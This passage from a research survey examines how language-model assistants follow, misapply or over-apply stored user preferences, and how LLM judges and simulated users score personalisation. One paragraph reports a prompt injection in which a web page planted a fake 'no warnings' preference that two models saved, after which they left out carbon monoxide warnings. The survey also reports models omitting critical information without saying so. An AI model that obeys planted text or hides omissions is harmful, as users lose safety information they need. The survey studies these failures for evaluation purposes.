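The 16-point gain over the relevant rules is substantial in practice, but it does not show how much the wording mattered, because the agent received feedback and further attempts as well as a differently structured rule. A condition with the rewritten rules and no checks would have separated these effects. The compliance rates also come from one person's preferences, so they may not hold for other programmers.

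Zhou and colleagues ran a larger test with simulated users on two sets of tasks. The agent learned rules from corrections, then did new tasks without learning more. On coding tasks, it violated 37.6% of the preferences in familiar scenarios and only 2.0% in unfamiliar ones, while an agent without memory violated all of them. On tasks that depended heavily on memory, it violated 60.5% in familiar scenarios and 97.0% in unfamiliar ones. The researchers attribute the 97.0% to requirements that none of the learned rules covered, and a check can enforce only the preferences that the system has already learned.

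Some preferences are also much easier to check than others. A program can count words or look for a leftover file, but checking that an edit preserved the explanation in a comment requires a language model to compare the old and new versions. TellOnce now tests each check on three to nine example cases before using it, and keeps the rule as ordinary advice if it cannot produce a reliable check. These tests show whether the check matches the rule, but the user may still disagree with the rule. If the rule is mistaken, a check pushes the agent to follow advice it might otherwise sensibly disregard.

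### The same preference in different words

The results for PROSE suggested that the wording and order of a description can matter. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using three months of real conversations between two people and an AI reading assistant. In one case, a user corrected a product analysis for focusing on market share instead of who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the same user asked about a different product without repeating the point.

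The researchers built 66 such cases. The person who held each preference judged whether it should affect the later answer. The tested model summarised the preference from the earlier conversation, and the researchers gave it that summary as an instruction either to follow or to follow if relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer 0 if it did not reflect the preference, 1 if it was a superficial attempt, and 2 if the preference changed its reasoning, structure or conclusions.

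| What the model received with the request | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen-Max | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| The earlier conversation | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| The preference, to follow | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| The preference, to follow if relevant | 1.11 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Adding the condition lowered the score for all three models, and for Qwen-Max it removed the whole benefit. The preference was relevant in every case, so the models must sometimes have misjudged its relevance or taken the condition as permission to ignore it. The differences are small and Yang and Liu did not test their significance, but the comparison changes only the wording of the preference, without the extra checks and attempts that TellOnce provides. The test also could not show whether the condition stops models from applying a preference where it doesn't fit. *PairPref*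 (2026) points out that even a correctly retrieved preference may not suit the current response.

Two of the three models averaged less than 1, the score for a superficial attempt, even with a direct instruction. Telling a model what a user wants evidently does not guarantee that it will follow the preference, although some of the summaries may have missed the point of the original correction.

When the models were given the user's preference, they more often presented claims, data or sources that the available material did not support. The share of answers that did so rose from 5.8% to 10.4% with the direct instruction, and to 10.1% with the earlier conversation. The models may have taken some of these details from the earlier conversation rather than inventing them. In the examples that Yang and Liu examined, the user preferred specific evidence, and the model supplied details that the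 material did not support. Because separate judges scored preference-following and checked for fabrication, such an answer could score well for following the preference while giving the user false information.

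## When following a preference makes the answer worse

A model can fail a user by following an accurate preference as well as by ignoring one. Sometimes the preference does not apply to the situation. Someone who enjoys jokes in everyday chat probably does not want them in a letter to a court. In other cases the preference does apply, but following it means losing something more important, as when a short answer leaves out a safety warning.

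Researchers call it over-personalisation when a model applies a preference or personal detail where it does not belong. *PersonaMem-v3* tests for three forms: returning to the same preference too often, revealing something private in the wrong setting, and bringing in details unrelated to the request. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes advice inflation, in which a model turns a neutral question into personal advice. In one of its test cases, a new parent who has been losing sleep asks for a plain explanation of what a balance sheet shows, and mentioning the baby would not help explain it.

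### Jokes in a formal letter

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave out preferences that do not suit the recipient of a message. The model has about 152 stored statements about an artificial user, including five style preferences that cover the assistant's role, the format, the tone, markers such as emoji or bold text, and a nickname. It then writes a message on the user's behalf, such as a loan application to a bank officer. With ten users, 39 combinations of recipient and task, and five preferences each, the model makes 1,950 decisions about whether to apply a preference.

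Three of the researchers labelled these decisions independently and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. In a message to a tax officer, for example, bold text is acceptable but a humorous tone is not. The benchmark has two scores:

- **Misapplication rate:** the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applies anyway.
- **Appropriate application rate:** the share of suitable preferences that the model applies.

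Suppose two of a user's five preferences suit a letter and three do not. A model that applies both suitable ones and two of the unsuitable ones has an appropriate application rate of 100% and a misapplication rate of 67%. If the two rates are equal, the model is not distinguishing between suitable and unsuitable preferences. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied |
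|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 82.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 38.5% |

One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and a message to an insurance agent came from "Rambo". Every model could list all of the user's preferences when asked, so these errors did not come from poor recall.

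Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more strongly also misapply them more, but this pattern is weak across the ten models. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.5, and it falls below 0.1 without Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences of either kind.

Within two model families, versions that reasoned before answering scored higher on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and applied more preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. One model's written reasoning suggests why, since it turned the user's preferences into a checklist and ticked off the sarcastic tone, the school-newsletter format and the nickname "Joker". A model that treats every stored preference as an instruction will misapply more of them as it gets better at following instructions.

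The prompt probably encouraged this, because it included an instruction to consider the stored statements when responding but no warning that some might be unsuitable. When the researchers added an instruction to leave out preferences that would break the norms of the task, Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate dropped from 86.5% to 12.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 53.0% to 14.0%. Both models still applied about 85% of the suitable preferences. With this instruction, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B also did better than the ordinary version on both rates. Yoon and colleagues stress that the instruction does not remove every error, and DeepSeek V3.2 still had a misapplication rate of 40.7%. But the large improvements suggest that several models could already judge what suits a bank officer but had not been doing so.

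The records were also incomplete. A user who says they like a humorous tone presumably wants it only when the assistant is talking to them, but the records didn't include that limit. Including it would have given the models less reason to joke with the bank.

### One request, two situations

*PairPref* covers preferences about the content of an answer and includes newer models. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. In one pair, a user who likes food hot enough to numb the mouth asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In one situation the user is eating alone, and in the other they are sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. The preference should decide the order only when the user is eating alone.

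Models do two tasks with each pair of situations. In the selection task, they choose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply follows the preference, two depart from it (one of them openly), and one answers a different question. In the writing task, they write their own answers. To succeed on a pair, a model must use the preference in one situation and set it aside in the other. Written answers must also suit the situation, as judged by DeepSeek V4 Flash.

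| Model | Pairs correct, selecting | Pairs correct, writing | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
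| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two tasks are scored differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable. A closer comparison uses only the pairs where a model had selected correctly in both situations. When the models wrote their own answers, GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times for 73% of its pairs, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 89% of its pairs.

In PairPref, a stricter instruction explaining that a preference can be true without applying helped less than the instruction in BenchPreS. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing from 17.9% to 26.8%, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse with it. The situations in PairPref are also subtler than those in BenchPreS. A letter to a court is obviously formal, but a model has to infer from a friend's hiccups that the friend cannot take spicy food.

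Some of the failures are also debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and is at a market counter with enough credit for coffee from the self-service urn, but not for anything better. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another coffee shop later. The judge marked this as a failure because the answer did not work within the user's budget. A person who really rules out ordinary coffee might have been happy with it.

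The percentages in the table are rough. No person checked the scores for written answers, and the researchers excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one dish for eating alone and another for sharing, which some users would find helpful. Two annotators checked 200 of the pairs and confirmed the intended contrast in 90% of them, but the researchers had first revised situations in 107 of those pairs, and the models had answered the unrevised versions.

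### Why models misapply preferences they can judge

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) investigated why a model might judge a preference correctly and then misapply it when writing a response. They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on BenchPreS and on RPEval, a benchmark that also includes preferences the user only implies. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 to 10 for leakage, which is how strongly the response reflected the preferences it should have left out.

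When Gemma 4 31B only had to label each BenchPreS preference "Apply" or "Suppress", it correctly rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. When it had to write the message, its leakage score was 9.44. The prompts explain part of this gap, because only the labelling prompt warned that a preference might conflict with the norms of the situation. Jang and colleagues therefore looked for the cause by ruling out alternatives:

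1. The model might lose track of which preferences are suitable once it has to write. To check, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read this information from the model's internal activity. Probes trained during the labelling task still worked during the writing task. In the middle and later layers, they scored between 0.8 and 1.0 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so the information was still there.
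2. The model might decide correctly and then write something that contradicts its decision. The researchers asked for the labels and the message in one response so that they could compare them. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, wrong labels that the message followed outnumbered correct labels that it contradicted.
3. This leaves the decision itself. Ministral 3 8B correctly rejected 84% of unsuitable BenchPreS preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to write the message.

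The researchers then measured how far the decision moved. For each preference, they calculated

s = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

from the probabilities the model gave to the two labels. With Ministral 3 8B on BenchPreS, merely announcing that a message would have to follow raised s by about 3. Take an unsuitable preference with s = −2, which gives "Apply" a probability of 12%. Adding 3 brings s to 1 and the probability to 73%, so the model now applies it. Telling the model to print a fixed phrase afterwards had almost no such effect. The model still tended to give suitable preferences higher scores than unsuitable ones, but it had become more willing to apply both.

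If writing the message distorts the decision, making the decision separately should help. The researchers had each model label the preferences in one request, then write the message in a second request that included those labels. The table shows the leakage scores on BenchPreS.

| Model | Writing only | Labelling and writing together | Labelling first, in a separate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
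| Ministral 3 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Separate labelling did not make the models neglect suitable preferences, as scores for fulfilling them rose for three models and stayed level for Gemma. The benefit of separate labelling was much smaller when users had only implied their preferences. In that test, the two Ministral models leaked more with separate labelling than when they labelled and wrote in one step.

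The evidence for a distorted decision is good but indirect. A model that only writes a message never produces a label, so a shift in labels may not explain why ordinary messages leak. A probe can also find information that the model does not use, and Jang and colleagues found that a probe's confidence did not reliably predict what the model would do. Deciding first helps whether or not their explanation is right. More reasoning did not bring the same improvement, as GPT-OSS-20B had a leakage score of about 8 on BenchPreS at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

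### Short answers that leave out a warning

A preference can be suitable and still do harm, and checking whether it is suitable does not help in that case. A preference for short answers, for example, applies to almost any question, including Maya's about her sleeping bag. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested how such a preference affects answers about health, money, law and safety.

In one of the 100 scenarios, a user with a portable generator and an attached garage asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to warn that running it in the garage can cause carbon monoxide poisoning. Each scenario has two or three critical items of information, which could change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional ones. The assistant's memory contains the relevant facts about the user and, in one condition, the line "Prefers short, simple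 answers". An item counts as missing only if two LLM judges both mark it absent.

| Model | Answers missing a critical item, no preference stored | With the preference stored | Missing an item without saying so, preference stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |
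| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 10% |

Every model left out critical information more often when it had the preference, and most of the incomplete answers did not disclose the omission. The judges often disagreed about whether an answer had disclosed an omission, so Cahyono counted one as undisclosed only when neither judge saw a disclosure.

Most of the loss came from shorter answers. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. The models preserved critical items to some extent. Across several kinds of note about the user, including the one about short answers, Gemini included 70% of critical items, compared with 88% without such a note, while its share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%. A short answer can still be safe, as when Gemini used 23 words to recommend a covered porch at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors.

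The preference for short answers also led some models to choose for the user when the choice depended on the user's own priorities, although the user had only asked for less text. In 20 scenarios, such as choosing between two types of life insurance, a good answer explains the trade-off. With no preference stored, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the preference stored, Gemini did so in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%.

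Cahyono tested two remedies in a harder condition, where the memory also described the user as anxious and the user asked for a simple answer. Without either remedy, DeepSeek left out a critical item in 47% of answers. An instruction never to omit decisive information, and to mention any omissions, reduced this to 31%. In the other remedy, the model listed the points the user must know before it was shown the preference, then wrote a simple answer that included them. This reduced the figure to 19%. For Gemini, the instruction mostly led the model to disclose omissions. The share of answers with undisclosed omissions fell from 54% to 5%, but the share missing any critical item fell only from 68% to 58%.

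The same harm can come from a preference the user never had. Cahyono asked the models to summarise a web page that included a line telling AI assistants that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. In later conversations, Gemini missed a critical item in 93% of answers and DeepSeek in 84%. Gemini's whole answer to the generator question was "Under an eave or awning." Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the false preference, and GPT-6 Luna's later answers did not get worse.

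### Right answers that become wrong

A preference can also change an answer from true to false. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave fourteen models multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their dataset, PERG, pairs 7,208 questions with preferences that should affect only the explanation, such as wanting concise answers or background information. A response passes only if it is correct and follows the preference.

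In one example, a model was asked whether evil spirits can possess people. Without a user preference to follow, it answered that possession isn't real. For a user who likes context and background, it discussed beliefs from various cultures and religions, then chose "Yes".

The main measure, called breakage, is the share of questions a model answered correctly without the preference but wrongly with it. It ranged from about 5% for GPT-4.1 to 26% for Mistral 7B. Breakage alone exaggerates the harm, however, because it ignores answers that changed from wrong to right. Okite and colleagues also report V, a measure of how much the two sets of correctly answered questions differ. If B is the breakage, the number of newly correct answers, as a share of the originally correct ones, is

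(1 − B)/(1 − V) − 1

| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Preference not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.5% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3% | 12.7% | 12.4% |

All three percentages are relative to the number of questions the model answered correctly without a preference. For the two strongest models, the gains nearly cancel the losses, so the preference mostly made their answers less stable. But GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B became clearly less accurate. Even some of the real losses may not come mainly from following the preference. When given five irrelevant preferences, on topics such as vegan skincare and online courses, Llama 3.3 70B gave wrong answers to 5.5% of the questions it had answered correctly without a preference, almost the same share as with one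 relevant preference.

Okite and colleagues' remedy is to answer the question first and then edit the answer to suit the preference. This cut Llama 3.3 70B's breakage from 5.6% to 1.1%, but Mistral 7B's breakage rose to 30.9%. Qwen3 8B ignored the preference 26.1% of the time, up from 7.2%.

Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that adding a user's history can cause factual errors, and that simulated users learned facts less accurately from a personalised model than from an ordinary one. But personal information does not seem to make models much more willing to endorse a user's mistakes. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested this by having users state wrong answers to exam questions. Eight of nine models agreed with the wrong philosophy answers about as often with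 personal information as without it, and seven of nine did so in law.

### How an answer key hides the cost

An answer key that rewards only compliance counts most of these failures as successes. The answer "Under an eave or awning" fully satisfies a recorded preference for very short answers without warnings. In PERG, the judge that scores preference-following is told to ignore correctness, so the answer about evil spirits could earn full marks for its background information. Okite and colleagues avoid this problem by also scoring correctness.

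The results from BenchPreS show how much models' scores can depend on the answer key. According to its labels, the correct decision is to apply the preference in 663 of the 1,950 cases and to leave it out in the other 1,287. A benchmark that ignored these labels might score models by the share of all preferences they applied. The table compares that score with one that gives credit for applying suitable preferences and leaving out unsuitable ones.

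| Model | Score for applying every preference | Score for correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.7% | 68.7% |

The ranking reverses completely. The score for correct decisions also has a weakness, because a model that ignored every preference would get 66%, nearly as much as GPT-5.2. Yoon and colleagues report the two rates separately, which makes such a model easy to spot.

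Adding a general quality score would catch only some failures. Yoon and colleagues had a judge rate how well each message achieved its purpose, from 1 to 5. With the preferences in memory, Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 4.86 to 3.75, but DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at 4.73 even though it misapplied 61% of unsuitable preferences. Missing information is even harder to score, because the judge needs a list of what the answer should contain. Cahyono supplied such lists, but language models wrote and checked them, and no experts in medicine, law or finance reviewed them.

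### Would users accept the cost?

One could reply that users should weigh these drawbacks themselves. A person who asks for short answers knows that they will leave something out, and may prefer to ask a follow-up question when they need more. They may already know about carbon monoxide. Someone else may want emoji in a letter to their landlord. A scorer who marks these answers down replaces the user's judgement with the researchers'.

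This reply is strongest for style and optional details. It is weaker for undisclosed omissions, because people cannot knowingly accept a loss they don't know about. Asking users to rate an answer straight after reading it would not settle the matter either, because a reader who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning may be happy with "Under an eave or awning."

Better evidence would come from people using assistants that have stored those users' own stated preferences. Researchers could ask each person to choose between a short answer and a fuller one, then reveal what the short answer left out and ask again. If most people kept the short answer, that would be good evidence that they accept the omissions. If they switched, the recorded preference was too broad. For over-personalisation, the user could read both versions of a letter before deciding which to send. *Memory-Aware Reward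 Modeling* (2026), which is about learning how people want models to use memory, contains two instructions that would suit such a comparison: not to force unrelated memories into an answer, and always to look for a connection with the user's life.

None of the five main studies asked users to make these choices. Cahyono came closest by having GPT-6 Luna play the user, read the answer and state a plan. The share of harmful or uninformed plans stayed between 20% and 23% in every condition, even after answers of only a few words. Cahyono attributes this to a capable model filling the gaps from its own knowledge, which a person asking about a generator may not have.

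## LLM judges and simulated users as scorers

An LLM judge can be as doubtful a substitute for a person as Cahyono's simulated user was. A developer typically gives the judge a text about the user, a request and two responses, and asks which response the user would prefer. Other judges score one response at a time. Either way, the developer treats the verdict as the user's own.

A judge can get the verdict wrong even when the profile is accurate. The profile may contain nothing relevant to the choice, or the judge may ignore it and pick the better-written response. The judge may also apply the profile too rigidly. This could easily happen with Maya's preference for short answers.

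Judges can also make errors about a user's priorities. A judge may correctly identify one response as warmer and the other as more precise, but still be unable to determine which quality matters more to this user. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, concludes that perceiving a response more accurately does not settle whose standards the judge should apply.

### Comparing the judge with the person

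The direct way to test a judge is to compare its verdict with the user's own. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) did this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, using four datasets of real people. The judge received a description of a person and two options, and had to choose the one that person had favoured or given, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4 was the best of the four models on average.

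| Dataset | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Which text fits the person's known attributes | 94.6% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot response the person preferred | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | How the person answered a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | How the person reacted to an upsetting news article | 59.1% |

The highest score, on Personal Reddit, is the least informative because one option openly reflects the description and the other does not, so the judge only has to match two texts. Dong and colleagues compare this task to a test of instruction-following. They attribute much of the difficulty elsewhere to "persona sparsity", meaning that a description often lacks the facts that would predict the choice. For instance, knowing that someone is a doctor reveals little about their favourite drinks.

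Only PRISM involved preferences between chatbot responses, and the description seems to have contributed almost nothing there. When the researchers removed everything except the participant's religion, GPT-4 was still right about 73% of the time. They explain that one response in a pair was often so much better that the choice was obvious whoever was asking. On OpinionQA, the same change lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, so the fuller description helped slightly.

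Dong and colleagues also had the judge state how certain it was, on a scale from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's certainty was high, its accuracy rose to 91% on PRISM and 80% on OpinionQA. They recommend keeping only high-certainty judgments when developers cannot ask the users themselves. But this discards most of the test cases, because GPT-4 was highly certain about only 12% of them on PRISM and 16% on OpinionQA. On PRISM, GPT-4 was also right in 88% of its high-certainty cases when it was given only the participant's religion. The filter therefore seems to have selected pairs with an obviously better response more than people whose preferences the judge could infer well.

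Profiles may change a judge's verdicts very little in other tasks too. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) added personas to judges that rate whether search results are relevant. For most models, the ratings stayed close to those of a judge without a persona, and agreement with people did not consistently improve. In Hong and colleagues' work, however, a true profile raised the evaluator's accuracy against users' own preferences by five points. How much a profile helps depends on what it contains and what the judge has to decide.

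In *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash was almost perfectly accurate when given the true grading criteria, but fell below 76% in every domain without them. The hard part was evidently working out what the user would want from each response. Models without a user profile also scored above chance, so even a score well above 50% does not prove that a judge has used information about the user.

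### Agreement with other people

Many developers check a judge against human annotators instead of the users themselves. For example, *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) collected 419 judgements from nine graduate students, who were given the same profile as the judge and chose the more personalised and useful response. The judge agreed with the majority of students 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge interprets a profile much as other people do.

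A judge's agreement with outside annotators is limited evidence that it is right about the user. Dong and colleagues gave 300 OpinionQA cases to three outside annotators each. The majority vote matched the real person's answer 63.3% of the time, almost the same as GPT-4's 62.3%. They also report that GPT-4 did better than people on the cases each was certain about, with 79% correct compared with 71%. Those figures come from only 48 and 42 cases, so chance could explain the difference.

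A judge that agrees with outsiders on 90% of two-way choices can be right about the user much less often. If the outsiders are right 63% of the time, the judge's accuracy lies between 53% and 73%, because it can gain or lose at most 10 percentage points on the choices where it disagrees with them. The 63% comes from a different task and may be too low for chatbot responses.

In a study of AI research tools, Balepur and colleagues found that an LLM judge strongly preferred personalised suggestions, but real users did not. Their system, MyScholarQA, reads papers that a researcher has chosen, writes a profile of their interests, and proposes actions for each report, such as adding a section on metrics. An LLM judge with information about artificial users preferred the personalised actions to generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. In a pilot study, five real users liked about 60% of both the personalised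 and the generic actions. The pilot was very small, and the tests differed, since the judge chose between sets of actions while the users accepted or rejected them.

The researchers then interviewed 21 other users for 90 minutes each. These users were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and parts of reports they reviewed. They complained, among other things, that profiles overstated their expertise and that actions narrowed the report too much. To test whether judges could have predicted the complaints, the researchers included two liked items for each item the same user had disliked, so a judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four LLM judges did significantly better than that, although they had the same material as the user, six worked examples and a definition of each kind of complaint. Balepur and colleagues accept that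 another prompt or a specially trained judge might succeed.

Another judge did better when checked against users. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave a judge a summary of each person's listening history and compared its verdicts with feedback from 47 listeners. The judge identified 66% of the episodes that clearly did not suit them. It could help screen recommendations before people receive them, though it would miss about a third of the clearly unsuitable ones.

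### Simulating the participants in PRISM-X

PRISM-X allows a more detailed comparison because Kirk and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave GPT-4o a participant's demographic details, statement about how an AI model should behave and description of their own values. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked the models as that person would. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

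To compare two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / 6

Two rankings that agree on four pairs and disagree on two have a tau of (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones score −1, and random ones average 0.

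| Source of the ranking | Correlation with people's overall results | Average tau with the participant's ranking | Named the participant's favourite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, reading the participant's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The participant's own ratings | – | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random guessing | – | 0 | 25% |

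The third row is there because participants' ratings did not always match their own rankings. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.57 means agreement on about 79% of pairs. The simulated users agreed with the participant on about 61% and 56% of pairs. The 0.57 may overstate how consistent people are, since they gave both answers within minutes of each other, but the simulated users fell far short of it.

### How correct totals can hide wrong verdicts

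The same simulated users reproduced the overall results almost perfectly but individual rankings poorly. This is possible because errors about individuals can cancel out. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer response A and 40 prefer response B. A judge that has no information about individuals picks A for 60 randomly chosen people and B for the other 40. Its totals are exactly right, but on average it is correct for only 52 people, 36 of those it assigned A and 16 of those it assigned B.

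PRISM-X found position bias in its simulated users. It put the four models in random order for every trial, and the simulated users that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Each model appeared first about equally often across the 1,855 trials, so the bias barely affected the totals, but it could easily decide the winner of a single trial.

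A calculation from the human results suggests that the simulated users gained little from the profiles. If the participants' odds ratios for ranking each model first hold for every pair of models, predicting the same ranking for everybody, in order of popularity, gives an expected tau of about 0.22. The simulated user that read the participant's conversations achieved the same tau, and the other achieved half that. Always naming the individually tuned model as the favourite would be right about 33% of the time. The simulated user that read the conversations was right 40.1% of the time, and the other did no better than 33%.

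The fixed ranking has an unfair advantage because it comes from the participants' own votes, which a developer would not have before running the study. A simulation that recovers the popularity order without votes is useful for choosing between models that differ a lot. But the simulated user given the conversations reversed the top two models, so its ranking was wrong on whether individual tuning beats pooled tuning, the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

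Simulated users also changed the conversations they were supposed to evaluate. GPT-5.4 rated how much users repeated details from the profile word for word on a scale of 1 to 10, and simulated users averaged 3.62 while people averaged 1.36. For naturalness, simulated users averaged 2.27 and people 7.28. Simulated users also praised and agreed with the assistant much more, and they avoided some contentious topics that real participants raised, such as abortion and immigration. Tests with simulated users could make personalisation look easier than it is, because a simulated user that recites its profile tells the assistant about preferences a person may never mention, such as wanting direct answers.

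Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly simple method with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and that newer simulators are trained on human behaviour. Those simulators may well do better, but they could still match the totals across people while getting individuals wrong, so they need checking against individual people's choices.

### Rewarding the appearance of personalisation

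More recent judges still have trouble with individual responses. Zhang and colleagues had three people compare generic and personalised responses, then had five LLM judges score the same pairs. A score of 3 is neutral, and higher scores favour the personalised response. The last column is the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the order of a judge's scores matches the order of the people's average ratings.

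| Judge | Average score | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every judge overestimated the benefit of personalisation. Llama 3.3 70B overestimated it most, yet its ratings had the highest correlation with human ratings. The two measures capture different errors. A judge that added a point to every human rating would have a perfect correlation, and a developer could correct it by subtracting a point. Subtracting a point would not fix a judge that ranks the responses in the wrong order.

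A correlation of 0.38 is better than it looks, because the annotators correlated at only 0.33 with one another. If a fourth annotator agreed with the others to the same degree, that person's ratings would correlate at roughly 0.44 with the average of the three, since averaging removes some of the noise. The best judges therefore did a little worse than a fourth annotator would, and the annotators were strangers guessing what the user would like. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, but these reached only about 0.3.

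Part of the inflation came from remarks announcing what the model knew about the user, which had barely affected the annotators' scores. Several open-weight judges scored responses with these remarks higher, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.39 points lower. GPT-5.4 was close to people, with a difference of 0.07. Models that often wrote such remarks also tended to reward them as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models. Even with so few models, this is a reason not to let a model judge its own personalised responses.

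*APM* tested whether a response could score highly for personalisation when the model that wrote it knew nothing about the user. The researchers told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about them. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the responses to 100 prompts. In one condition it had no user profile, and in another it had a persona that Qwen had never received.

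| How the response was written | General quality | Personalisation, judge had no profile | Personalisation, judge had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no special instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no special instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 0.68 |

Pretending to know the user more than doubled the personalisation score from the judge with a persona, from 0.81 to 1.78, even though it lowered general quality. The effect was far greater when the judge had no persona, so giving it one helped a lot, and 1.78 is still a very low score. But a benchmark that compares two responses would tend to pick the one that pretends to know the user as more personalised. Neither model knew anything about the user, so the smaller model's lower scores show that general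 ability also affected the personalisation score. The researchers describe the scale as running from 1 to 10, but averages below 1 mean that the judge sometimes gave scores below 1.

### Setting preferences at random

*APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping) makes users' preferences random. The benchmark has ten user attributes that show in how a person writes, such as enthusiastic, verbose or anxious, and ten response principles, such as persuasive, casual or gentle. A hidden table of numbers, the matrix C, determines which principles go with which attributes. For example, enthusiastic users may want persuasive responses in one run and responses that are not casual in the next.

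Each attribute aᵢ is 1 if the user has it, −1 if they have its opposite and 0 if it plays no part. The strength of the user's preference for principle j is

qⱼ = Cⱼ₁·a₁ + Cⱼ₂·a₂ + …

where a negative value means that the user wants the response to avoid the principle. The judge never decides whether a response is "personalised". It only scores how strongly the response shows each principle, much as PLUME's judge scores each preference separately. If gⱼ(y) is the score for principle j, the reward is

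r = q₁·g₁(y) + q₂·g₂(y) + …

The researchers prove that a model without personalisation has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases. The proof takes four steps, in which E means the average over all possible draws:

1. Putting the first formula into the second turns the reward into a sum of terms of the form Cⱼᵢ·aᵢ·gⱼ(y), one for each combination of attribute and principle.
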